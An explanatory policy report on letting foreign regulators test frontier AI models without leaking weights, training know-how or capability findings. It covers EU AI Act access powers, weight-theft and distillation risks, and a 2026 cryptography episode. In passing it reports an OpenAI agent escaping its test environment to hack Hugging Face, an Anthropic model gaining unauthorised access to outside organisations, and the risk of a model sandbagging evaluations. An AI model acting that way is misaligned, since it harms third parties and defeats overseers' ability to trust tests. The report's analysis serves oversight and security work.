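# Showing frontier AI models to foreign regulators without leaking weights and secrets

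## What foreign regulators ask to see and what developers protect

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available, usually a large language model, which responds to text with text. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, and people use them nearly everywhere. Many governments therefore have to judge the safety of models developed in other countries, and some want to examine them. A developer may share that aim but still resist, because an examination can expose its most valuable secrets abroad. Its home government may resist for the same reason.

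The most valuable of those secrets is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training. During training, a program works through vast quantities of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts the text better. A comparatively short piece of software then combines a user's words with the weights to compute a reply, so anyone who has the weights, that software and the hardware to run it can use the model without its developer. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish the model from the system that a customer uses, which adds an interface, connections to data and safety filters. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without those filters.

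Developers of closed models keep the weights on machines they control and sell access to the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The developer can log the requests, limit them, or cut the customer off. Developers of open models publish the weights instead. Fortune (2026) pointed out that users can download these models and run them on their own computers, beyond the control of developers and governments.

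Weights are stored in a computer file, and every copy works as well as the original. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft, and the copies can't be recalled. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, turned up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors and inadequate protections. The leak is a troubling example for anyone who proposes giving models to regulators, because Meta had chosen the recipients itself.

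### Three kinds of secret

The LLaMA leak exposed little besides the model's weights. People who downloaded the files could run the model but could not learn from them how Meta had cleaned its data or which training experiments had failed.

The second kind of knowledge is process knowledge, meaning the training methods, data recipes and engineering know-how that would help someone build a similar model. Hurel and colleagues treat its loss as a separate threat, which they call "capability reconstruction". Their example is a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2025 with economic espionage and with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software platform of the data centres where Google trains its models. Such information could help someone build a model sooner, though they would still need the chips, the data and the staff. Process knowledge may also keep its value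 for longer than stolen weights, since a good training method can be used for the next model too, while stolen weights don't improve after the theft.

Capability findings describe what a model can do in tests and how the testers got it to do it. In April 2026 Anthropic, a US developer, announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published findings on Mythos six days later, and that security experts cited them widely. Readers learned something about the model's abilities without getting its weights or training method.

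Published findings are usually less sensitive than the test transcripts behind them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that detailed transcripts might contain hazardous information, such as material about specific pathogens, weaknesses in the model's safeguards, and methods of scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps). A thief could use some of this information with a different model.

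### Three depths of access

People who test models classify access by how much of the model's inner workings the tester can see. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads outputs, as a customer does. But it can also allow tests that customers can't run. Charnock and colleagues include testing versions of a model that its developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and testing with the safety filters switched off.

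Grey-box access gives a tester partial access to a model's internals. The tester might see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the tester chooses, also counts as grey-box access.

With white-box access, a tester can examine the whole model, including its weights. The tester can also read and alter activations and use gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the result.

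A tester may want written information as well as access to the model. Charnock and colleagues pair each depth of access with an amount of written information, roughly as follows.

| Depth | What the tester can do with the model | What the developer discloses about it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts, read outputs | Topics left out of the training data; the standing instructions the model runs under; a list of safety measures |
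| Grey-box | Also see probabilities and some activations; fine-tune on chosen data | Share of the training data with both harmless and dangerous uses; test methods; how well the safety filters perform |
| White-box | Also inspect and alter all internals; set the objective for further training | How the developer collected and filtered its data; full internal test reports; transcripts of attempts to break the safeguards |

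The pairing is a proposal, and the two columns can vary independently. For example, an examiner could read the whole data recipe without sending the model a prompt. The right-hand column covers most of the process knowledge an examiner would receive, along with the developer's own capability findings, so a rule that protected only the weights would leave both unprotected.

White-box access also doesn't require the developer to hand over the model. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester can use white-box tools through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or can work at the developer's premises. Under such arrangements, which researchers call structured access, the outsider can use the model in defined, supervised ways but never gets a copy. Hurel and colleagues give the highest exposure rating to white-box access, which they define to include the weights, the architecture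 and the training data. The actual exposure depends heavily on where the files are while the tester works.

### Who is asking

The European Commission's AI Office has legal authority over models that foreign developers offer in the EU. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against those developers by requesting documents, obtaining access to models for evaluation and imposing fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). By October it had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews first reported and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays. Two incidents over the summer prompted the requests. An OpenAI agent (a model acting on its own through software tools) escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.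 Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office judged insufficient.

According to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, the requests covered issues such as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". These concern a company's practices and documents, so it can answer without handing over its weights. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes that regulators examine a developer's decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test, and when to stop testing. Nobody currently requires developers to disclose these as decisions. A record of them might embarrass a company, but it would help a rival build a model far less than a data recipe would.

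The EU gained hands-on access to Anthropic's strongest model by agreement, and through a different body, its cybersecurity agency ENISA. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman confirmed that Anthropic had given ENISA access to Mythos 5, The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported. The agency already had OpenAI's latest models. This was three months after Mythos 5's release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

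Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical staff but no power to compel anyone. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It still assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, by Hurel and colleagues' count, and in the spring of 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to have Mythos for safety testing. Developers may be more willing to cooperate with a body that cannot fine them, but they can also refuse. For that reason, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called in July 2026 for a British regulator able to force access for testing, as MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law, according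 to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

Private evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, test models by arrangement with the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want this work to grow into a profession like financial auditing, with independent experts who see confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. A developer can choose its evaluator, bind it by contract and drop it after a leak, but it cannot choose its regulator. Much of the research on secure access concerns private evaluators. Hurel and colleagues expressly exclude government regulators from their analysis, so their findings need some care when applied to the AI Office.

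Rival governments rarely get to ask developers about their models, though their reasons for asking may be ordinary. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials privately worry about Mythos, a model they cannot obtain and fear someone could turn into an offensive cyber weapon. European regulators have much the same worry. A state could use knowledge of what the model can do to defend its own networks or to carry out an attack, and a developer cannot tell from the question how the answer will be used.

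### One developer, one regulator and one intelligence service

In a hypothetical case, a US developer has trained a model that may be able to break into company networks without human help. The developer sells access to the model in Europe through an API but keeps the weights in the United States. A European regulator wants to test the model, and an intelligence service in a third country wants whatever the regulator receives.

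The service can target the regulator's network, staff or contractors instead of the developer, and the developer has little say in how well the regulator guards them. During the talks that preceded ENISA's access, a journalist asked whether the European Commission was preparing safeguards in case a model reached its agencies. The spokesman said it would take the necessary precautions but gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The developer also can't decide alone whether to give a foreign regulator access, because its home government can forbid it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' use of two models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026).

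In this case the regulator belongs to an ally, and the danger is that somebody steals from it. If the third state's own regulator asks for access, the recipient is the adversary. A promise to store the material carefully then doesn't help, because the protection has to work against the regulator's own staff.

Suppose the European regulator wants to know whether the model can take over a company's network unaided. The developer could send a signed summary of its own tests. If the service stole the summary, it would gain only a capability finding, but the regulator would have to take the developer's word for the results. The developer could instead let the regulator's staff run their own tests over a network. They would learn more, but their transcripts would be worth stealing. The developer could also invite two inspectors to its offices to examine the internals on its own machines and leave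 with notes. Or it could send the regulator the weights. The regulator could then run any test its hardware allowed, but a single successful break-in would give the service the model.

European rules do not yet specify where on this range a developer should stop. The Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it never defines the term. Brundage and colleagues ask for access deep enough to satisfy the auditor and secure enough to satisfy the company. They would give full reports to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and redacted ones to the public. In the imagined case, the regulator and the developer would then be arguing over how much the developer must show, to whom and in what form, for the regulator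 to reach a sound judgement, and how much of that the service could use.

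## What can leak at each level of access

In May 2026 a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a chart showing which kinds of loss each kind of access exposes a developer to. Hurel and colleagues, who wrote the report, held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project. The chart's ratings cover private evaluators rather than government regulators, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical.

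### Seven risks and a matrix

The report sorts the dangers into seven categories. Model theft means getting a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Capability reconstruction means rebuilding the model's abilities from stolen knowledge of how it was made. In model manipulation, an intruder alters the model, for example by corrupting its training data, and everyone who uses it afterwards gets the altered version. A jailbreak gets past the model's safety training for one session without changing the model. Accidental exposure happens without an adversary. The other two, stolen evaluator logins and evaluator access left open after the work ends, are ordinary computer security problems.

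Stolen logins and forgotten accounts make all the other risks worse. In August 2025, Google's security researchers reported that thieves had stolen the digital tokens connecting Salesloft's Drift chatbot to the customer records of companies that used it, then exported large volumes of those companies' data. The thieves didn't have to break into each company because a trusted supplier already had access. A regulator with an account on a developer's servers would be in much the same position as that supplier.

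Hurel and colleagues then rate how far each kind of access would help each kind of attack. High means that the access is a main route and the attack would be much harder without it. Medium means that the access helps appreciably, and Low that it helps only a little or indirectly. Their ratings for the three risks that bear most directly on a developer's secrets look like this:

| What the evaluator can do | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Accidental exposure |
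|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read outputs | Medium | Low | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | High |
| Alter the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | Medium |
| See training data and methods | Not rated | High | High |
| See test data and results | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium |

Training data and methods are the only material rated High for capability reconstruction, so a request for documents alone could expose what is most useful to a rival. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to alter the internals the riskiest access of all, despite its fairly low ratings in this table, because they also rate it High for manipulation, jailbreaks and harmful use.

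The matrix has two limitations. The row for reading internals covers everything from a few activations to the complete weights, so its High rating probably overstates the danger of more limited grey-box access. The ratings also measure how much the access would help an attacker, not how much damage the attack would do. Hurel and colleagues place test results among the least risky things to share overall, but the events of December 2026 make that judgement harder to accept.

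The taskforce also proposes safeguards against each risk. Many are contractual, such as intellectual property clauses, duties to destroy data and expiry dates for access. These depend on the evaluator having signed a contract or a memorandum of understanding. A regulator using legal powers may have signed neither, and the developer would then have to rely more on technical controls, such as a workspace that blocks file exports.

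### Theft of the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware. It defines five security levels according to the strongest attacker that a developer's defences could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker the defences could probably stop |
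|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups, and insiders such as disgruntled staff |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber services |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those services |

RAND warned that stopping the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years. A foreign intelligence service that wanted a frontier model badly enough would rank at the fourth or fifth level of attacker capability.

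Security levels apply separately to every place that holds a copy of the weights. If a developer at level 4 gives the weights to a regulator at level 2, an attacker can target the regulator and face only level 2 defences. Each further copy adds to the risk. If ten regulators hold the weights and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing them in a given year, the chance that at least one copy escapes that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a developer might trust each of ten allied regulators and still refuse to send weights to all of them.

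The scale is no help with a rival state's regulator, which would have no need to steal what it had been given.

### The LLaMA leak

The RUSI report gives only one example of a model leaking after outsiders received it for research, Meta's LLaMA in 2023. The licence ruled out commercial use, but the researchers downloaded the files to their own machines, and Meta then had to rely on every one of them to keep to the terms. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

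That June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, faulting the company for releasing LLaMA without "restricting access to the underlying data, software, and model" (cited in Hurel and colleagues). Meta had placed no technical limit on what the recipients could do with the files.

The leak seems to have done little damage. LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and in July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download the weights of its successor. Leaking a model that its developer considered too dangerous to release would be far more serious.

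### Carrying weights out through a narrow interface

A developer avoids Meta's mistake by keeping the weights and giving the regulator only a network interface. An intruder who had broken into the servers might still try to send the weights out through that interface in small pieces, but the developer can make this very slow by limiting how much data can leave.

Take a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, and an interface that lets out 40 megabytes of text a day:

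- Size of the weights: 1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes
- Time to carry them out: 2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 40 megabytes a day = 50,000 days, or about 137 years

Forty megabytes is roughly seven million words of English, enough for a substantial programme of tests. The intruder could first shrink the weights by storing each parameter in half a byte. This would usually lower the copy's quality somewhat, and it would cut the time to about 34 years, by which time the model would be worthless.

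The cap protects only the route it covers. Over an ordinary uncapped connection of one gigabit a second, the same 2 terabytes would take about four and a half hours to send. The cap would also be hard to apply to a popular commercial service, which sends its customers far more than 40 megabytes a day. The cap suits a separate channel for a regulator, with few users and predictable traffic.

An interface can also reveal some information about the weights. Hurel and colleagues note that in 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered a small part of a commercial language model by querying it from outside, though far less than a working copy.

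### Distillation

Distillation gets around the cap because it doesn't move the original weights. The copier sends the stronger model many questions and trains another model to imitate its answers. The second model has different weights but gains some of the first one's abilities. Black-box access is enough to do this, which is why the RUSI matrix rates prompts and outputs Medium for theft.

A leak can involve very little text. In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University reported in *Alpaca* that they had trained the smallest version of LLaMA on 52,000 short examples written by an OpenAI model. The examples cost less than $500 and fill a little over 20 megabytes, so an interface capped at 40 megabytes a day would have let them all out within a day.

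Alpaca was a crude imitation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) tested models made in a similar way and found that they copied ChatGPT's manner much better than its knowledge. But in its 2025 paper on the model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that several smaller models became far better at mathematics and programming after being trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. If each example took up 5,000 bytes, the whole set would be 4 gigabytes. At 40 megabytes a day, it would take 100 days to leak the examples and 137 years to leak the weights.

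Grey-box access can make distillation more efficient. A tester who sees the probability of every possible next word learns more from each answer than one who sees only the word the model chose. The model's unedited reasoning also helps, since it shows the steps as well as the result.

The US government treats distillation as a matter of national security. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in 2025. Hurel and colleagues point out that OpenAI alleged misuse of an interface open to customers, not a break-in.

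Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The officials have a point, since developers everywhere distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the practice isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

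The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has mattered. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody has published the training records that would settle the question. The American account is incomplete, because a company that distils still needs a capable starting model, chips to train it on and engineers who know what to ask.

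For a model already on sale, a regulator's account adds little to this danger, because someone trying to copy the model can become a customer. The regulator's access matters more if it covers an unreleased model, or shows probabilities and reasoning that customers never see. In those cases the developer has a reason to limit the number of queries and log them, and the daily cap in the calculation would still be far too high.

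### Capability findings and the cryptography episode of 2026

In the last months of 2026, some test results became more sensitive than anything else the testers had handled. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) explains that many of its methods depend on mathematical problems that people have found extremely hard to solve. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses and disclosed them to the public on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026).

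The statement describes the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public and gives almost no detail. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The dates could help an outsider work out which generation of model made the discovery, and so roughly how much computing power the work required. A state that learned the methods could try them on its own machines without running the American model.

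US officials had been worrying about this for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the officials that progress on the relevant mathematics was much faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

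The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping service, reportedly responded by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026) summarises the New York Times report of this request in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had.

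The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Goldwasser is right, secrecy allows time to replace the weak methods, and its value depends on how long that takes.

Replacing current encryption could take years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to newer encryption by mid-2027. US government agencies have until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. New encryption can't protect messages already copied, so a leaked method of attack could expose secrets from years before the leak.

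Even news of a weakness, without the details, had consequences. On 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin noted that the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems in its guidance to remove several encryption methods, but did not say that anyone had weakened those methods. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, still fell sharply in price.

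Anthropic has handled other findings of this kind more openly. In July 2026 it published an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that neither attack affected systems in use. Shortly before the December announcement, the company published research on lattice cryptography, another family of methods, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the US government. All of this was cryptography research done with powerful models, and Anthropic's decision whether to publish seems to have depended mainly on who relied on the method under attack.

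This complicates any scheme that grades risk by depth of access. If a European regulator had tested one of the unreleased models on cryptography, its staff might have stumbled on the same weaknesses using only prompts and replies. Their transcripts would then have held a secret that the US government was trying to contain. The RUSI matrix rates accidental exposure through queries as Low and exposure of test results as High, but in a case like this the queries produce the test results.

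Testing a version of the model without its safeguards would increase the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI are now strengthening those safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. A version without them is therefore the most likely to produce something dangerous, though evaluators would also learn the most from it.

An allied government that uses the same encryption needs to know which methods to replace and how urgently, but it can act without knowing how the attack works. A rival government needs the same warning to protect its own banks and hospitals, but its code-breakers could use even the warning as a hint about where to look.

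The NSA is considering whether to require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and to insist on seeing significant findings first, according to The Jerusalem Post. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. The United States grants clearances almost exclusively to its own citizens, so extending such a rule to outside evaluators would shut out nearly all of a foreign regulator's staff, even those of close allies.

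## Laws that require disclosure to a foreign regulator

A US clearance rule of that kind could conflict with the European Union's AI Act, which lets a regulator in Brussels demand information that the US government may want to restrict to Americans. A developer from outside the EU that offers a general-purpose AI model there must normally appoint a local representative to deal with the authorities. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that frontier models passed some time ago.

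### Documents first, then the model

Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical file that the Act obliges developers to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines. The technical file describes the model's design, the training methods, the origin and selection of the data, and the computing power used. For a model with systemic risk, it also describes the developer's tests and their results. The Commission does not receive the weights at this stage, but it can already obtain much of the developer's process knowledge.

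Article 92 covers hands-on testing. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Office may do this to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the documents it obtained under Article 91 were insufficient. It may also do this to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. For either purpose, the Commission can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

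Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The dialogue could show that the Office needs less access than it thought, or none, but the developer cannot require the Office to hold one.

The industry association CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to treat access to a model as a last resort. Article 92 only partly supports this. The AI Office must find the documents insufficient before it tests a model for compliance, but it can investigate a systemic risk without asking for documents first.

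### Fines and confidentiality

The highest fine under the EU's AI Act is €15 million or 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is greater (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Under Article 101, the same maximum applies to refusing access and to breaching the Act's other duties, so a developer could be fined the maximum for withholding a model that nobody had shown to be dangerous. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal.

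In return, Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that they strictly need, must take "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. But the article allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under suitable confidentiality agreements, so a US developer's file may leave the EU.

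### How far access can go

Article 92 did not specify how deep the Commission's access could go. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, settles much of this. It gives a non-exhaustive list of what the Commission may request, which includes access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The list also includes the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model" and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

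Each decision to request access must specify the technical means, the model components, the conditions and the deadline. Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the work. The Commission may also set minimum requirements for speed and throughput, so a developer could keep the 40-megabyte daily cap calculated earlier only if it left the Commission enough capacity for its tests.

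The Commission may also require the developer to turn off any logging that could record what the Commission does with the model, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The developer would then lose one way to notice misuse.

Outside experts must promise to keep what they see confidential and to maintain appropriate security protocols. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has such protocols or access to them. The developer may submit "reasoned observations" against an expert. The Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the Act's criteria, and even then it does not have to. The dismissal clause cites the wrong paragraph for the developer's observations, presumably a drafting error.

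If the Commission starts proceedings that could end in a fine for one developer, its file may contain documents from another. The accused developer can ask to see the file once it has received the Commission's preliminary findings. Its own staff receive copies with the other developer's secrets blacked out. It can also name a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may read the documents in full under terms set by the Commission but may not share the contents with their client. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers.

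During the investigation and for three years after it, these outside advisers must tell the Commission if they take a job with the accused developer or another company in the same markets. The experts who test models for the Commission have no such duty, although they may see far more. EU law binds them to professional secrecy even after their work ends, but an expert could still examine one developer's model and then go to work for its rival.

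The Commission may ask a developer to mark the confidential parts of its documents, and may treat the documents as not confidential if the developer fails to do so. If the Commission decides to disclose a marked part, the developer has one week to object. Developers that volunteer documents for such a case agree to the same rules on access to the file.

### Three responses to the March draft

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and invited comments. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) called the proposed access "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate". The association, which represents computer, communications and internet companies, wanted the Commission to favour access through APIs. It also objected that one expert could examine competing developers' models and accidentally reveal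 one developer's secrets to another.

The software industry group BSA (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the Commission to remove weights from the list. It argued that governments expect developers to guard their weights closely, so governments should not force developers to share them. BSA also feared that forced sharing would set a precedent for countries with weaker security or hostile interests. It instead proposed API access with an audit trail, tests designed jointly with the developer, or secure computing environments that leave the weights in the developer's custody.

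BSA cited the Code of Practice in support, saying that it lets signatories give evaluators API access, on-site testing or secure hardware instead of the weights. But the measure it cites covers independent evaluators to whom a developer gives access. It does not limit the Commission's powers, which come from the Act.

Uuk (2026) supported deep access in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Uuk cited METR's April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR had warned that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. This is good evidence that some tests need more access than a customer gets. It is weaker evidence for handing over weights because,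 according to Uuk, METR needed to see the model's internal reasoning, which a developer can show over a network.

The three groups also disagreed about whether the Commission should have the power to require logs to be switched off. CCIA Europe argued that switching them off would conflict with the developer's duty under the Act to keep its model secure, and BSA found no basis for the power in Article 92. Uuk welcomed the power because a developer that could watch the Commission's tests might adapt the model to pass them.

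The final text differs from the draft in several places. The middle column follows the three groups' descriptions of the draft.

| Subject | March draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, infrastructure and employee-level access | Included | Included |
| Logging of the Commission's access | Commission may have it disabled and removed | Commission may have it disabled, as far as the evaluation requires |
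| Developer's objection to an expert | No formal way to object | Reasoned observations |
| Expert's interests | No declaration required | Declaration required |
| Method of sharing live data through an API | No role for the developer | Commission may invite the developer's proposals |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

The industry groups gained some procedural protection but lost on the depth of access. BSA had asked for a compulsory structured dialogue, but it stayed optional. Uuk won the declaration of interests but not a 12-month ban on experts joining AI developers after their work. Uuk also wanted a published summary of an evaluation's findings, but the final text does not require one.

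CCIA Europe also argued that an implementing regulation cannot add to the powers in the Act. The Commission has a reasonable answer on weights, since the Act grants access to "the general-purpose AI model", and the weights are most of the model. The objection is stronger against interim measures. The regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market in urgent cases, before it has opened proceedings, on initial evidence of an infringement. Article 92 does not grant this power, and a developer that lost access to the European market this way would have good reason to take the question to court.

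### Where the weights would go

The regulation does not specify where the Commission would examine a model's weights. Officials could work on the developer's servers, at its offices or on machines in Brussels, depending on the conditions in each decision. The AI Office has invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations", according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. The regulation does not use this term, which suggests testers working inside the developer's organisation.

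The regulation also sets no security standard for the Commission's own systems. Article 78 requires "adequate and effective" measures, and a separate 2023 EU regulation obliges the EU's institutions to manage their cyber risks. Neither specifies which attackers a machine holding frontier weights should withstand. Developers, by contrast, are expected under the Code of Practice to state which attackers their defences should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. That corresponds roughly to the third of RAND's five security levels.

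CCIA Europe had asked for a strong cybersecurity provision modelled on EU data protection law. The final text extends the security and deletion duties of Article 78 to outside experts, but it adds no detail about what those duties involve and does not require security clearance. A government that allowed only cleared people to see certain findings would have to negotiate that restriction separately with the EU.

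The Commission's most cautious option would be to leave the weights on the developer's machines and specify this in its decision. The regulation doesn't prevent this, but a developer can't count on it and has no right under the regulation to propose a location.

### What signatories of the Code send to the AI Office

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice send the AI Office several documents without a formal request. They first submit an unredacted copy of their framework, which describes how they assess and control serious risks. By the time they put a model on the EU market, they also submit a report on that model, which explains why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and covers the test results and the measures protecting the model. The report includes raw evidence of the model's capabilities, in the form of at least five random samples of inputs and outputs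 from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more samples.

Signatories must also report serious incidents. They have five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as the theft of its weights.

The public receives much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, but these exceptions don't justify withholding the same material from the AI Office.

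The Code allows a signatory to redact the Office's own copy of the model report only where national security laws that apply to the signatory require it. The US government could therefore keep a US developer's finding from the Office, but only by placing the developer under a legal obligation. An informal request, such as the one the NSA reportedly made about cryptography research, would not seem to be enough. A developer that wanted to honour such a request while complying with the Code might have to ask its own government for a binding order.

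### The requests of 2026 and the Act's reach

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

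Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the questions also covered physical security and the access that developers give to outside evaluators. A detailed answer about a company's defences would help a thief, so even a request meant to improve security creates a document that the Commission must guard. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

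If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she later said the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world.

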